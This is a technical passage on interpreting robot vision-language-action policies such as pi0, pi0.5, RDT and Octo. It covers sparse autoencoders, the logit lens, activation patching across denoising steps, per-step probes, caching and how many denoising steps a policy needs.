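| Khayatan and colleagues, DiMaS | pi0.5, SmolVLA | Second-to-last layer of the action expert | Changing |

The main result of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* comes from the replayed-task experiment, in which pi0.5 followed another task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The experiment edited the action expert, so the result isn't evidence about the backbone.

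### Sparse autoencoders on the backbone

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five policies. Each one encodes an activation $h$ and rebuilds it as

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W^\top z + b,$$

where TopK keeps the 64 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that $\hat h$ keeps what the policy needs. The stricter test is to put $\hat h$ in place of $h$ while the robot runs and count successes.

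Base OpenVLA's autoencoders explained 87% to 96% of the variance, but inserting them at any layer except the last reduced success to zero. OpenVLA selects each action from 256 bins, and small errors shifted the selection to the wrong bin. The version with continuous actions had a 99.2% success rate with the same kind of insertion. pi0 also produces continuous actions, so it shouldn't have this particular problem.

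Grant and colleagues tested an autoencoder for pi0.5's backbone that averages over tokens and writes the same reconstruction to every position. On the object tasks, with 20 episodes per layer, the success rate was 0% at layers 0 to 12, 5% at layer 13 and 60% to 85% at layers 14 to 17. They infer that late activations vary little between positions.

The cache suggests another explanation. An edit to the output of layer 14 can change only three of the 18 cached layers, and an edit to the output of layer 17, the last one, can't change any. An autoencoder at layer 17 could return random numbers without affecting the robot, so success there is not evidence that the autoencoder is good. The results at layers 14 to 16 need a control that adds an error of equal size in a random direction.

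Autoencoders that treated each token separately preserved the instruction better. On pi0.5, a direction built from 32 autoencoder features restored the goal in 64 of 150 episodes, compared with 74 for the original direction at the same layer. In GR00T, passing the instruction edit through such an autoencoder at layer 6 gave 88 successes in 100, compared with 93 without it. At layer 2, successes fell more sharply, from 94 to 66. A version that averaged over tokens gave 10 successes at layer 6, no better than a random direction.

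Grant and colleagues recount that other groups have changed pi0.5's behaviour with such features. Swann and colleagues used them to steer which object a real robot chose when the prompt was empty, and Jin and colleagues lowered task success by suppressing features tied to task events. In these experiments, for a policy with an action expert, a feature's layer and its side of the interface matter as much as its label.

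### The logit lens has less to read

The logit lens needs an output layer that maps the backbone's activations to something interpretable. pi0-FAST has one, with action tokens in its vocabulary. Häon and colleagues used a similar method on it, but projected fixed weight vectors onto the vocabulary instead of the activations for a given input. Action tokens were among the highest-scoring tokens at every layer and were most common at the last.

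Flow-matching pi0 uses PaliGemma's vocabulary, which has no trained action tokens. The flow-matching loss changes the lower layers without training the output layer to match, so a lens may give words that no longer reflect what the activations do. pi0.5 is a better candidate because its backbone is also trained to predict words and FAST tokens. Even then, the lens would only show which tokens the backbone ranks highest, and the action expert might produce a different action.

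RDT uses only T5's encoder, which doesn't predict words, and SigLIP outputs image features. Diffusion Policy has no vocabulary either. For Octo, a researcher could pass the readout token from an earlier layer to the diffusion head and observe the resulting action under fixed noise. The output would at least be a movement, but the head was trained only on the last layer's version of that token, so a poor movement might only mean that the earlier layer uses different coordinates. Learning a linear map from each earlier layer to the last would reduce that problem.

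### Frozen encoders can keep their old tools

RDT's SigLIP and T5-XXL are frozen, so they compute the same activations as the originals for the same image or sentence. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on that exact version of SigLIP will therefore work as before on RDT's image encoder, if the layer and image preprocessing match. Probes and sparse autoencoders trained on T5-base can likewise be reused on Octo's frozen copy.

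The images still differ from those in SigLIP's training data. A dictionary that works on web photographs may poorly reconstruct close-ups from a wrist camera. In X-VLA, an autoencoder trained on LIBERO explained 99% of the variance at layer 0 on LIBERO, but only 34% on data from WidowX, a different robot arm. New scenes and any difference in fine-tuned weights could both contribute to such a gap, but with a frozen encoder, only the new inputs need checking.

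RDT's adaptors are also new, and they determine which SigLIP features reach the denoiser in usable form. An old label for a SigLIP feature can correctly describe what is in the image, but we can't infer from it whether the robot uses that information.

GR00T is the closest tested case to RDT because its vision-language model, Eagle, is frozen. Adding the instruction's effect back to Eagle's activations restored the goal in 93 of 100 episodes, compared with 3 for the filler alone. An encoder that never trained on robot data can therefore hold a signal that steers a robot. However, Grant and colleagues computed that signal from robot runs, so they didn't test whether a direction from earlier work on Eagle would transfer. Eagle also processes images and text together, while RDT encodes them separately.

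Fine-tuning changes a backbone's weights, so analysis tools made for the original backbone need to be checked again. Häon and colleagues found interpretable patterns at similar rates in PaliGemma's neurons before and after robot training, but individual neurons may still have changed meaning. The researchers also warn that a vector associated with "up" may behave differently in another model or task.

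Grant and colleagues compared base OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT on identical images. The cosine similarity of their average activations was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 and fell to between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. Both models had already been trained on robot actions, so the comparison doesn't measure the change from the original language model.

A feature can also reverse while similarity stays high. The vectors $(100, 1)$ and $(100, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, although their second entries have opposite signs. A safer check for pi0 is to run the same labelled images through the original PaliGemma and the fine-tuned backbone, then measure the old probe's accuracy on both. For an autoencoder, the check is to measure its reconstruction error on both networks, then the policy's task success with the reconstruction inserted.

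Diffusion Policy's image encoder and Octo's backbone trained from scratch, so they have no original version to borrow tools from.

### Replacing all the conditioning

Before patching part of a policy, it is worth replacing the whole interface, because the correct result is known. Let $S(c, \xi)$ be the action chunk that the sampler produces from conditioning $c$ and random numbers $\xi$. For two observations A and B:

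1. Put the model in evaluation mode and fix $\xi$.
2. Run A and B normally with the same $\xi$ to get $S(c_A, \xi)$ and $S(c_B, \xi)$, and save B's conditioning.
3. Run A again with $\xi$, replacing its conditioning with B's before the first denoising step and keeping the replacement for all steps.
4. Compare the result with $S(c_B, \xi)$. Apart from rounding, the two should match.

What to copy depends on the policy.

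| Policy | Conditioning to take from B | Random numbers to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, convolutional | The observation vector $c$, which includes robot state | Starting noise, plus the noise added at each step under DDPM |
| Octo | The readout embedding $e$ | Starting noise, plus the noise added at each step |
| RDT | Adapted image, text and state tokens, the text mask, the control frequency and the flags for used action entries | Starting noise in all 128 entries |
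| pi0 | Cached keys and values at all 18 layers, the prefix mask, the number of real prefix tokens and the robot state | Starting noise |
| pi0.5 | The same as pi0, but the robot state is already in the cache | Starting noise |

Octo has a single input to replace. In the other policies, which have several, a mismatch usually means that one input still comes from A. In pi0, the robot state is easy to miss because it isn't in the cache. In RDT, the state has to be replaced before block 1, while it is still separate from the noisy actions.

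Both runs have to use the same noise because, as in the one-number policy, a change in noise can change the action by itself. If the second run drew new noise, a patch that had no effect could appear to reverse the action. Grant and colleagues measured a related error when they replayed recorded activations in pi0.5's action expert. The original starting noise reproduced the original action exactly, while two fresh draws gave errors of 2.18 and 3.73, compared with an action size of 1.03.

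Once the full swap works, the researcher can replace one part, such as RDT's text tokens or pi0's cache at a single layer. If $\tilde A$ is the resulting chunk, a simple score for how far it moved from A's action towards B's is

$$r = \frac{\langle \tilde A - S(c_A,\xi),\; S(c_B,\xi) - S(c_A,\xi)\rangle}{\|S(c_B,\xi) - S(c_A,\xi)\|^2}.$$

The score is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it reproduces the full swap. It becomes unstable when A and B lead to nearly the same action, which can happen for some starting noises and not others. In the one-number example, suppose A's demonstrations contain $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, while B's are all $+1$. If the starting noise is $+1$, both observations lead to $+1$ and the score is undefined, but if it is $-1$, they lead to opposite actions and the score can be computed. A fair test therefore uses many starting noises and reports how many gave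 no usable score.

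## Analysing the parts that repeat at every denoising step

If a researcher patches an activation in pi0's action expert at the third of ten denoising steps and the predicted velocity changes, the result shows an effect on only that prediction, for one noisy action chunk at one noise level. The seven remaining steps can amplify, shrink or remove the change before the robot gets an action. Probes have the same limit, since a property found at the third step may be gone by the tenth.

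### Attention shifts over a fixed cache

An action token's attention to the cache can change at every step because its query changes, even though the cached keys don't. *StairVLA* (2026) measured this in pi0 and GR00T at 100 points along the denoising path. In both models, the share of attention on each group of conditioning tokens changed during denoising, and it changed more in the action network's first layer than in its last. The paper also describes a shift from prompt-related tokens to image tokens late in denoising. It suggests that the last layer is steadier because the action tokens have absorbed much of the conditioning by that layer and so depend less on attention to the original tokens.

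Attention weights can't establish that the policy first determines what to do and then where to do it, because pi0's image tokens may already contain information from the instruction.

A small attention weight can also matter. *LiLa-WAM* (2026) presents a policy that predicts future visual features along with actions. Attention from its visual tokens to its action tokens stayed low throughout denoising, yet suppressing that attention lowered performance on ten simulated tasks. The policy's action expert has no attention mask, so its visual tokens also change at every step.

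### From one prediction to the final action

To find how the conditioning affects the final action, number the denoising steps from 0 to $M-1$ and write the Euler rule as

$$A_{m+1} = A_m + \delta\,v(A_m, m, c).$$

Now change $c$ slightly and keep the starting noise fixed. At step $m$, the direct effect on the chunk is $\delta\,\partial v_m/\partial c$. Each later step $j$ carries the existing change forward and adds the denoiser's response to the altered chunk, which multiplies the change by $I + \delta\,\partial v_j/\partial A$. Summing over all the steps gives the total effect:

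$$\frac{dA_M}{dc} = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\left[\prod_{j=m+1}^{M-1}\left(I + \delta\,\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial A}\right)\right]\delta\,\frac{\partial v_m}{\partial c}.$$

The factors for later steps go on the left, and the derivatives are those along the actual sampling path.

As a two-step example of the formula, let $v = c - A$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 2$, starting from $A = 0$. The first step moves $A$ to 1 and the second moves it to 1.5. The direct effect of $c$ is 0.5 at both steps, but the second step multiplies the first step's contribution by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The final action's sensitivity to $c$ is therefore 0.25 through the first step and 0.5 through the second, or 0.75 in total.

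| Where $c$ changes from 2 to 4 | Final action | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.5 | 0 |
| First step only | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Second step only | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Both steps | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Measuring only the predicted velocity would show the same effect at both steps, but the first step has half as much influence on the action as the second because a larger $A$ lowers the velocity at the second step.

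Automatic differentiation can compute every term of the sum in one backward pass. The researcher gives each denoising step its own copy of the conditioning and differentiates one number in the final chunk with respect to all the copies. The gradient for each copy is that step's term. For pi0, the conditioning to copy is the cached keys and values.

The sum changes slightly for the other samplers. With the DDPM rule in Octo and Diffusion Policy, the direct effect is $-\alpha\gamma\,\partial\varepsilon_\theta/\partial c$ and the later factors are $\alpha(I - \gamma\,\partial\varepsilon_\theta/\partial A)$, where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ come from the schedule for that step. For RDT, the sum also includes terms for the solver's stored estimate.

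The terms also depend on how many steps the sampler takes. If the example used four steps of 0.25, the last step's sensitivity would be 0.25 instead of 0.5. *ProbeFlow* (2026) compares its method, which adapts the number of steps, with fixed schedules of 2 to 50 steps. The second step of two starts at a much lower noise level than the second step of 50, so it makes sense to compare steps by noise level instead of by step number.

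### Swapping the conditioning at one step

The total-effect formula applies to small changes. Replacing one scene or instruction with another is a large change, and the effects of large changes at separate steps do not necessarily sum to the total effect.

Addition can fail badly in the one-number policy. In this example, the policy starts at $-1$ and takes ten Euler steps with the conditioning for $o$ ($+1$ and $-1$ equally common), switching to the conditioning for $o'$ (always $+1$) at chosen steps.

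| Steps that use the conditioning for $o'$ | Final action |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| Any single step from the 1st to the 8th | −1 |
| 9th only | +1 |
| 10th only | +1 |
| First four together | −1 |
| First six together | +1 |
| All ten | +1 |

At the seventh step, the swap changes the denoiser's guess almost as much as possible, but the last three steps undo that change completely. Swapping at only one of the first six steps cannot change the outcome, although swapping at all six can. Testing each step separately would therefore miss the influence of the early steps.

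The last Euler step, which starts at $\tau = 0.9$ and has size 0.1, lands exactly on the denoiser's current guess of the clean chunk, so a swap there affects the action directly. It also means that the factor $I + \delta\,\partial v/\partial A$ for this step equals the derivative of the guess with respect to the noisy chunk. In the toy policy that derivative is practically zero near $\pm 1$, so small changes from earlier steps can vanish. If every observation had exactly one demonstrated action, a perfect denoiser's guess would not depend on the noisy chunk, and only the conditioning at the last step would matter.

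Real denoisers may respond differently to a late swap because the swap creates inputs that did not occur in training. Just before the tenth step, the toy chunk is at −0.93. A demonstration of $+1$ could produce that value only with starting noise of about −18. The perfect denoiser still predicts $+1$, but a trained network might base its prediction on the nearly finished chunk instead of the new conditioning. Swapping at an early step or using pairs of observations with similar actions reduces this problem.

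A useful set of experiments therefore has three parts:

1. Swap the conditioning at each step alone.
2. Swap it at the first step, then the first two, and so on, to find when the new conditioning has had enough time to change the outcome.
3. Swap it at every step except one, to see whether the remaining steps can compensate.

The researcher replaces the same conditioning and holds the same random numbers fixed as in a full swap, whose result serves as the reference. In pi0, both caches fit easily in memory, so the researcher can switch between them at any step. In RDT, restarting a run partway also requires the solver's stored estimate.

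### What the methods cost

A single-step swap needs new denoiser calls only from the swapped step onward, so a swap at the sixth step can reuse the first five steps of the ordinary run. Testing each of $M$ steps alone therefore takes $M(M+1)/2$ denoiser calls, plus $M$ for the ordinary run. The table uses Diffusion Policy's convolutional version with ten DDIM steps and a Push-T observation.

| | Octo | Diffusion Policy | RDT | pi0 |
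|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising steps | 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Activations per chunk at 16 bits | 31 KB | 1.6 MB | 38 MB | 18 MB |
| Denoiser calls for all single-step swaps | 230 | 65 | 20 | 65 |
| Probes, one per layer or block and step | 60 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| Gradients for one output number | 15,360 | 1,320 | about 45 million | about 75 million |

At pi0's speed of 2.7 ms per denoising step, 65 calls take under 0.2 seconds for one pair of observations and one starting noise. Octo needs the most calls of the four, but each call runs only a three-layer network. Diffusion Policy would need 5,150 calls with the 100 steps it uses in simulation, which is a good reason to test steps in groups of ten instead.

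Storage is a bigger obstacle for the large models. Recording every step of 40,000 chunks takes about 1.2 gigabytes for Octo, 740 gigabytes for pi0 and 1.5 terabytes for RDT. Saving the starting noise and rerunning the policy takes almost no space, but it reproduces the same steps only if the sampler is deterministic or the researcher also saves its random numbers.

### Probes for one step or for all

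A probe trained on all the denoising steps together can miss information that is present at each of them. Suppose an activation is $+1$ for a red cup and $-1$ for a blue one at an early step, with the signs reversed at a late step. A linear probe trained on either step alone would identify the colour perfectly, but one trained equally on both would do no better than chance. Applying each step's probe to every other step shows whether the direction that encodes colour stays the same. All ten activations from a chunk should also go in the same set, training or test, because they share an observation and starting noise.

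High accuracy at a late step may only mean that the probe is reading the nearly finished action. For a chunk noised as in pi0's training, take one action entry with variance 1 and independent noise. The best linear prediction of the clean value from the noisy one has

$$R^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + (1-\tau)^2}.$$

This is 0.01 at $\tau = 0.1$, 0.50 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.99 at $\tau = 0.9$. During sampling, the starting noise helps determine the action, so the exact values will differ. The fair baseline is a second probe trained on the noisy chunk at the same step.

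Khayatan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each layer and denoising step of SmolVLA's action expert to tell fast movements from slow ones. In the later steps, accuracy was close to 100% at every layer, which is expected if the noisy action chunk already contains information about speed. The accuracy of over 93% in deeper layers at the first step is more informative, because the chunk is still pure noise. However, the action expert receives the starting noise as input and the backbone doesn't, which gives the expert an advantage wherever the noise affects speed. The classifiers also had to separate only the slowest and fastest quarters of the data.

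The classifier's direction was not useful for steering, despite the classifier's high accuracy. At a late step where the fast and slow groups were perfectly separable, adding the direction to the fast group's activations moved them but did not make them resemble the slow group's.

DiMaS uses ten maps, one per denoising step. Fitting them took about 85 minutes for one set of tasks, with roughly 3,500 activations in each group. The edits were meant to slow the robot. In pi0.5, they did so most reliably at layers 15 to 17, but at layers 3 to 9 they tended to speed it up. Khayatan and colleagues applied the maps at all ten steps, so these results can't show which steps matter. Applying one map at a time would test this without fitting new maps.

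Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained autoencoders on pi0.5's action expert, one per layer and task suite instead of one per denoising step. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions left task success at 96% to 97%, about the same as without the replacement. But success collapsed when they scaled selected features in the action expert, under nearly every scoring method used to choose them, whereas changing a single feature had little effect on the backbone.

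This contrast could arise because the action expert is closer to the output and because an edit applied at every step enters the total-effect sum ten times, so it doesn't show that the expert's features are more meaningful. Testing the edit at only one step, along with a random change of the same size, would show how much of the collapse comes from repetition and how much from the chosen feature.

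### How much changes between steps

Researchers who want faster policies have measured how much computation successive denoising steps repeat. Han, Han and Yi (2026), in *AdaVLA*, compare the velocity at the current step, $v_\tau$, with the velocity halfway from there to the end, $v_{\text{mid}}$:

$$C = \frac{\|v_\tau - v_{\text{mid}}\|}{\|v_{\text{mid}}\|}.$$

If $C$ is below a threshold, AdaVLA uses $v_{\text{mid}}$ to jump straight to the final chunk. Otherwise it takes a shorter step and checks again. The threshold was 0.15 for pi0.5 and 0.002 for X-VLA, so a change that counts as small in pi0.5 can be large in X-VLA.

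| Policy on LIBERO | Success | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| pi0.5, ten steps | 98.65% | 959 ms |
| pi0.5 with AdaVLA | 99.45% | 513 ms |
| X-VLA, ten steps | 98.50% | 388 ms |
| X-VLA with AdaVLA | 98.90% | 173 ms |

The times come from a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots. AdaVLA also prunes the backbone's feed-forward layers, but most of the speedup comes from taking fewer denoising steps. Adaptive steps alone cut pi0.5's time to 532 ms without lowering the success rate, while pruning alone cut it to 926 ms. Each step takes about 54 ms, so adaptive steps skipped roughly eight steps per chunk. That leaves about two, the minimum needed to compute $C$, so the first check must usually have passed.

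For the first check, which starts from pure noise, $C$ has a simple interpretation. If $g_0$ and $g_{\text{mid}}$ are the denoiser's guesses of the clean chunk at the two points, the Euler rule gives

$$v_{\text{mid}} - v_0 = 2\,(g_{\text{mid}} - g_0).$$

A low $C$ therefore means the guess changed little compared with the velocity. In the one-number policy with two equally common actions, starting at $+1$ gives $C = 2.9$, because the guess moves from 0 to 0.76. If all the demonstrations agree, $C$ is 0.

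The velocity also contains the starting noise, so $C$ can be small even when the guess changes substantially. For example, if the noise is −2 and the guess rises 38%, from 0.40 to 0.55, $C$ is only 0.11 and would pass pi0.5's threshold.

Han and colleagues found that AdaVLA used its maximum number of steps around grasping and placing, and when an object fell unexpectedly. They interpret this as the policy doing more computation at difficult moments. Differences in timing between demonstrators could also explain it. If some close the gripper slightly earlier than others, the first guess will lie between open and closed, then move to one or the other during denoising. Plotting the gripper and arm parts of the guess separately would help distinguish these explanations.

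Ji, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Block-wise Adaptive Caching for Accelerating Diffusion Policy*, measured the cosine similarity between internal features at neighbouring denoising steps in the transformer version of Diffusion Policy. The similarity varied over the course of denoising, and each attention or feed-forward block had its own pattern. They used these patterns to decide when to recompute a block and when to reuse its last output.

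With about ten updates per block, sampling ran 3.4 to 3.6 times faster. On data from skilled demonstrators, the listed scores average 0.78 for the original policy and 0.79 with caching. The paper prints 0.76 for the original, which overstates the benefit of caching. On data from demonstrators of mixed skill, both average 0.78. Updating all blocks together at regular intervals did much worse there, averaging 0.52 and failing every time on a task where two arms must pass a hammer between containers.

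The failures point to a risk in activation patching. When Ji and colleagues first gave each block its own schedule, some feed-forward blocks recomputed their output from stale inputs, and their errors suddenly grew. On Tool Hang, scores fell to 0.03 and 0.05 for two sets of checkpoints. They recovered to 0.49 and 0.55 once the worst earlier blocks were made to update whenever the feed-forward blocks that depended on them did. Copying one activation from an early step to a late one creates the same kind of mismatch, so a bad result may have little to do with what the activation represents. Patching between two runs at the same step avoids this mismatch.

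Caching results are evidence about whether a component needs to be recomputed at every denoising step, but a component that can be cached can still be essential to the task. If a block adds the same vector at every step, a program can compute the vector once and reuse it, but deleting the block could still make the robot drop a cup. Success rate is also a coarse measure, since reusing a feature might change the robot's path without causing a failure.

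### How many steps a policy needs

One denoising step is often enough on LIBERO. In Han and colleagues' tests of pi0.5, a single step succeeded 97.05% of the time, five steps 98.00% and ten steps 98.65%. Using one step instead of ten still more than doubled the failures, from 27 to 59 in 2,000 trials per setting. A single Euler step from noise outputs the denoiser's first guess, which for a perfect denoiser is the average demonstrated action. The high one-step success rate suggests that this average is usually good enough on these tasks.

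*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion on 28 robot-learning benchmarks. It compared regression and flow-matching policies that used the same networks and found a gap of more than 5% on only a few tasks, mainly those requiring high precision. Averaging the actions from 64 starting noises only lowered success on Push-T from 97% to 95%.

When Pan and colleagues sampled actions at a symmetrical Push-T position, all of them went to the same side, whereas Chi and colleagues saw their policy choose both sides about equally often. Both observations could be correct, because the two teams trained different models. Competing actions in the demonstrations may still explain part of flow matching's advantage over regression, which fell from 20 percentage points to 8 when Pan and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with ones from a deterministic policy.

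They also built a policy with exactly two steps. The first predicts an action from a blank input. The second receives 0.9 times that prediction and predicts the action again, having trained on noisy versions of real actions. They fine-tuned pi0 in each of three ways:

| Method | Objects | Goals | Spatial relations | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, one pass | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 78.0% |
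| Two steps | 95.8% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 82.2% |
| Flow matching, ten steps | 97.4% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 81.6% |

Two denoising steps performed about as well as ten. The second step helped only when training included noise and gave each step its own target. Without a target for the intermediate step, or without the step index as an input, the policy performed worse than one trained by regression. The network evidently benefits from computing something different at each step, which supports training a separate probe for each step, even when the policy has only two.

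More steps don't necessarily make the action more sensitive to the observation. Pan and colleagues prove a bound for cases where the actions for each observation form a single, sufficiently concentrated peak. If the velocity's sensitivity to the observation never exceeds $L$, the final action's sensitivity is at most

$$L\sqrt{1 + 1/\kappa},$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means a narrower peak. With $\kappa = 1$, the total effect can exceed the largest sensitivity at any one noise level by no more than about 41%. The bound applies to the exact flow with infinitely many steps, and it does not cover a choice between separate actions, where a small change in the scene can flip the outcome.

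Their measurements agree with the bound. They made small changes to the action the robot executed, so that the robot reached a slightly different state, and compared the policy's outputs. Regression was more sensitive than flow matching in all five comparisons. For example, on Push-T with exact object positions, sensitivity was 0.90 for regression and 0.45 for flow matching.

These results come mostly from benchmarks with few demonstrations per task. Octo, by contrast, was pretrained on a large, varied dataset, where similar scenes are more likely to have conflicting actions, and its diffusion head beat regression by a wide margin. Pan and colleagues leave open what role conflicting actions play in multi-task training.

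A policy designed for one step would make single-pass tools much easier to use. *OGPO* (2026) describes a network that predicts the average velocity over the whole path from noise to action, which allows control at 90 Hz or more. Each action token then has one activation per layer, and the total effect of the conditioning equals its direct effect. *OGPO* cautions that a single step may lower action quality, especially when the distribution of actions is complex. The starting noise remains an input, so researchers would still have to hold it fixed when comparing two observations.
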